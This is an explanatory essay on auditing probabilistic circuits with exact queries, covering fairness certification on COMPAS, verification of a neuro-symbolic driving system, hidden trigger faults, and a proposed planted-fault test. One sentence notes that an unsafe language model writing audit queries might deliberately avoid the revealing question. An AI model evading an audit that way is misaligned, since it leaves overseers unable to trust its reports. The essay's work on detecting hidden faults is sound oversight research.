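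Earlier work could search for these patterns only in naive Bayes models, which treat all features as independent once the decision is known. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) extended the search to circuits. Its program adds one feature value at a time and computes the gap from exact conditional probabilities. It also computes an upper limit on the gap that covers every way of adding further values. If the limit is below the threshold, the program skips those cases. If the search ends without finding a pattern, the program has proved that the model is fair at that threshold.

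The tested circuits were trained on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend. Some learned from data that another method had "repaired" to make groups look more alike. The table compares statistical parity, a common measure of how much the rate of favourable decisions differs between groups, with the patterns found in these tests.

| Degree of repair | Statistical parity gap | Patterns above 0.05 | Patterns above 0.1 | Largest pattern |
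|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 1,320 | 311 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 894 | 74 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

An auditor who checked only statistical parity would probably approve the last four models, although each has hundreds of patterns above 0.05. The model with the smallest parity gap has more of these patterns than the other three. Every number here comes from a precise calculation, so the parity check fails because it measures the wrong thing. The search can also show that a model is fair at a given threshold. The model with a repair of 0.9 is fair at a threshold of 0.12 because its largest pattern is 0.112.

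The results of an audit can themselves be too long to read. Another COMPAS model had 1,164 patterns with a gap above 0.1, so Selvam and colleagues looked for short summaries. One pattern concerns people with a low-to-medium supervision level who reveal that they are not married. The gap stays above 0.1 whatever else they reveal, so this one pattern covers 512 of the 1,164.

These models are very small, with 7 features for COMPAS, 8 for the Income dataset and 13 for Adult, another income dataset. On COMPAS, finding the largest pattern took 24 seconds, against 40 seconds to check every possible pattern. On Adult, the largest gap the exact search had found after ten minutes was 0.673. In the same time, a random search that favours promising cases found a gap of 0.687 and about three times as many patterns. The larger gap shows that the exact search had not finished, so it could not yet certify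 anything. The random search is better at finding problems, but it can never prove that there are none.

### Verifying a circuit joined to a neural network

Many practical systems use a neural network to interpret images and a circuit to reason about the results. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether small changes to an image could change such a system's conclusion. In the paper's driving example, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. A circuit computes the probability that the car obeys the rule to brake for a red light or a car ahead.

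The car obeys the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates with no red light and no car in front. If the networks assign probabilities of 0.7 to braking, 0.6 to a red light and 0.8 to a car in front, the circuit computes the probability that the car obeys the rule in one pass, as 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

The calculation gets harder when the image can vary. Suppose small changes to it can move the probability of braking between 0.6 and 0.9, a red light between 0.3 and 0.4, and a car ahead between 0.7 and 0.8. The highest and lowest results occur when each probability is at one end of its range, so the auditor has to check eight combinations, and finds that the probability of obeying the rule lies between 0.648 and 0.921. With 40 probabilities there would be about 10^12 combinations, and Manginas and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even after compilation.

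They therefore use a faster method that passes whole ranges through the network and the circuit. In this example, the simplest version lets the probabilities of braking and accelerating vary separately, although they must add up to 1. The resulting range, 0.612 to 0.984, is wider than necessary but certain to contain every possible result. The system passes because the lower end is above their threshold of 0.5. If the range had included 0.5, the test would have been inconclusive.

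Manginas and colleagues applied the method to a real driving dataset with two six-layer networks. A successful proof shows that small changes to a particular image don't affect the conclusion, but not that the network recognises red lights correctly.

### Events and concepts that a circuit cannot easily handle

The auditor can compute the probability of any event that restricts each variable separately, such as "it rains, the first bridge is closed and the temperature is below zero", by changing only the circuit's inputs and evaluating it once. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works because a product of separate functions, one for each variable, is compatible with every decomposable circuit.

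Other events depend on how the variables combine, which can make their probabilities hard to compute even when the model is very simple. Suppose an auditor wants the probability that no two jammed streets meet at a junction. Even if every street is jammed independently with probability 1/2, so that the model is a single product node, the answer requires counting the sets of streets in which no two meet, which is #P-hard for road networks in general.

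Exact probabilities can be computed for some compound events. Vergari and colleagues show that a structured-decomposable circuit can give the exact probability of a logical formula if the formula also has a compatible circuit, and the computation time depends on the sizes of both circuits. For text, Van den Broeck describes events as automata, which are simple machines that read one token at a time and store only their current state. An automaton that checks for the phrase "gets cold" needs three states and six connections between them. If an automaton has *m* connections, a hidden Markov model with *h* states can compute the probability that the next *n* tokens will satisfy the automaton's condition in time proportional to n × m × h². For "gets cold", 100 tokens and 32,768 hidden states, that is about 640 billion steps, which is feasible. But an automaton that checks whether a text mentions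 all of 40 names needs a separate state for each combination of names that may have already appeared, or 2^40 states.

An auditor also needs to know what the circuit's variables mean. The probability of a hidden state is as easy to compute as the probability of a word, but an auditor can't tell from it what the state represents. The auditor could guess a label for each state from the words it tends to produce, but at one minute per state, labeling all 32,768 would take about 14 working weeks, and some of the labels would be wrong.

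How much this matters depends on how the AI system uses its world model. If it uses only predictions about observed variables, an auditor can get all of those predictions without knowing what the hidden states mean. The two rain circuits, for example, have different hidden structures but give the same results for every query about observed variables. If a planner uses the hidden states directly, an auditor who queries only observed variables could miss something important.

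When no variable represents the concept of interest, researchers can train a classifier to stand in for it. Van den Broeck describes a method for estimating how toxic a language model's future text will be, using a circuit and a log-linear classifier that scores a text by multiplying one weight per token. Because each weight depends on only one token, the circuit can compute the classifier's exact average score over all possible continuations, but the classifier only approximates what people mean by toxicity. Van den Broeck warns that a system can easily be non-toxic by repeating a bland response or producing gibberish. Concepts such as manipulation, which depend on people's intentions and beliefs, would probably be much harder to capture with one weight per token.

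### Exact answers about an inaccurate model

In the three-bridge example, the probability of 10^-9 depends on the model's assumption that floods close each bridge independently. Suppose that in reality a flood closes all three with the same probability of 0.01 as before, and otherwise closes none. The true probability that all three close is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5, ten thousand times higher. The query still computed the model's probability correctly, and the error comes from the model's false assumption of independence.

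*tractable probabilistic modeling with probabilistic circuits* (Vergari, 2024) describes all practical reasoning as "tractable inference over an approximate model". *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Choi, 2023) makes a similar point about audits. To check whether loan decisions are biased against one gender, an auditor may compare the average decisions for men and women, which requires knowing how income and other features are distributed in each group. A guarantee of fairness holds only for the distribution used in the audit. Rare events are especially risky because a model that is accurate overall can still be badly wrong about them, as Leland and Choi showed.

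Queries can help reveal such errors if the auditor has some outside knowledge. In the bridge model, the second bridge has only about a 0.1% chance of being closed when the first is closed. If floods close all the bridges together, the correct figure is about 9%. An engineer who knows the river would probably notice the difference. This check uses probabilities that people have experience with, rather than a one-in-a-billion probability that nobody can judge directly.

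Ctrl-G's circuit imitates a language model, so even an exact answer about the circuit may be wrong about the language model. This can make the circuit's nonzero probabilities inaccurate, but Ctrl-G's output is still guaranteed to follow its rules, because that guarantee depends only on the probabilities that are zero. If a certain next word would make a rule impossible to satisfy, the circuit assigns zero probability to satisfying the rule after that word. Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for the word by this zero, so it never chooses the word.

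### Too many questions

Even if each query is easy to answer, there may be too many to ask. With 40 binary variables, an auditor can set each one to 0 or 1 or leave it open, which gives 3^40, or about 1.2 × 10^19, partial assignments. At a million queries per second, checking them all would take about 385,000 years.

An auditor often doesn't have to check every combination of values to find a hidden fault. Suppose a circuit has 40 variables that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a separate variable that records whether harm occurs. A hidden fault gives harm a probability of 0.5 when 12 of the 40 variables have particular values, and one in a million otherwise. There are about 2.3 × 10^13 possible triggers, too many to test one by one. But the auditor can assume that harm has occurred and ask for the probability of each variable's value. The 12 trigger values each have a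 probability of about 0.996, while the other 28 variables stay at 0.5, so the auditor can identify the trigger with 41 passes through the circuit.

This method can miss a more complicated fault. If harm is likely whenever an odd number of the 12 variables equal 1, knowing that harm has occurred leaves each variable's probability of being 1 at 0.5. The auditor could then start from one complete assignment and change one variable at a time. Changing any of the 12 switches the probability of harm between 0.5 and one in a million, while changing the others has no effect. This again takes about 40 queries. Both methods work because the model has a variable for harm, so lacking a variable for the relevant outcome can be a worse problem than having too many combinations to check. Thousands of unrelated faults would be harder to separate, but a single marginal would still give the total probability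 of harm.

#### Searching for the worst case

An auditor can also use optimisation to cover many questions at once. Selvam and colleagues prove that no partial assignment can make a decision more likely than the most favourable complete assignment does, because the probability given partial information is a weighted average over all the ways of filling in the rest. If the probability of a crash is at most 0.3 in every complete state of the other variables, no partial information can raise it above 0.3. One optimisation over complete states can therefore bound the probability for all 3^40 partial assignments.

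Their algorithm takes time at most quadratic in the circuit's size. It requires a deterministic circuit with the decision variable at the top and compatible parts below it, so most of the largest learned circuits don't qualify. It also can't determine whether a model is fair, because a discrimination pattern compares two probabilities based on different information, so the fairness program uses the maxima it computes only to rule out parts of its search.

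For marginal MAP, sampling can sometimes replace an exact search. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) develops methods whose answers are very likely to be close to the best one, and which can also certify answers from other programs. In a simple version, the auditor samples assignments, computes the exact probability of each, and chooses the most probable. If the best assignment has a probability above 0.01, 300 samples have at least a 95% chance of including it. But if its probability is 10^-9, reaching a 95% chance again takes three billion samples.

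#### Queries written by machines

Language models could write queries, run them and suggest follow-up questions far faster than people. None of the audits described above tested this. The quality of the queries would matter more than their number, since a billion queries would take one day to cover less than one ten-billionth of the 3^40 partial assignments.

Exact queries make it easier for an auditor to use suggestions from an untrusted source. If a language model reports that harm has a probability of 0.5 under a certain combination of circumstances, the auditor can confirm this with two passes through the circuit. A report that nothing is wrong is much weaker evidence, because the language model may have missed the right question or, if it is unsafe, avoided it. People also have to check that each query matches its description, particularly for concepts such as manipulation.

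#### Proofs of general properties

Some single queries prove general statements. If the probability that "the bridge is closed and the route crosses it" is zero, no setting of the other 38 variables allows it. One pass through the circuit rules out 2^38 complete states, or about 275 billion. This works because the circuit has no negative terms that could cancel positive ones. The software must also avoid rounding a very small probability down to zero.

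Other properties can be proved from the circuit's structure. If the root is a product node with rain on one side and traffic on the other, the two are independent in every circumstance. If a program compiled the circuit from a source that people can read, they can prove a property of the source and apply it to the circuit, provided they have a certificate that the two agree. All these methods require a precise statement of the property, so they are more useful for a rule such as "never route cars across a closed bridge" than for a general requirement to avoid harm.

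### A test with planted faults

Researchers could measure how well queries replace reading a circuit by hiding known faults in circuits and asking auditors to find them. The circuits could all have the same 40 labelled variables but range from 10,000 to a billion edges. Some faults would affect a labelled outcome, such as a crash, and others a compound event, such as a chain of jams that cuts the city in two. Others would involve a concept with no variable of its own, such as drivers misleading the system about their destination. Some circuits should have no planted faults, to show how often auditors raise false alarms.

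One team of auditors would get only samples from each circuit. A second could ask exact queries, and a third could ask exact queries and inspect the graph. All three would have the same time and computing power, and could use language models. Comparing the first two teams would show how much exact answers help, especially with rare faults, and comparing the last two would show how much inspecting the graph adds.

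If the second team found as many faults as the third at every circuit size, this kind of audit would not require a readable circuit. If the second team found the crashes but missed most of the misleading drivers, while the third team found both, auditors would still need to read at least part of the circuit. If both teams missed the misleading drivers even in the smallest circuits, the missing variable would be the cause, rather than the circuit's size.
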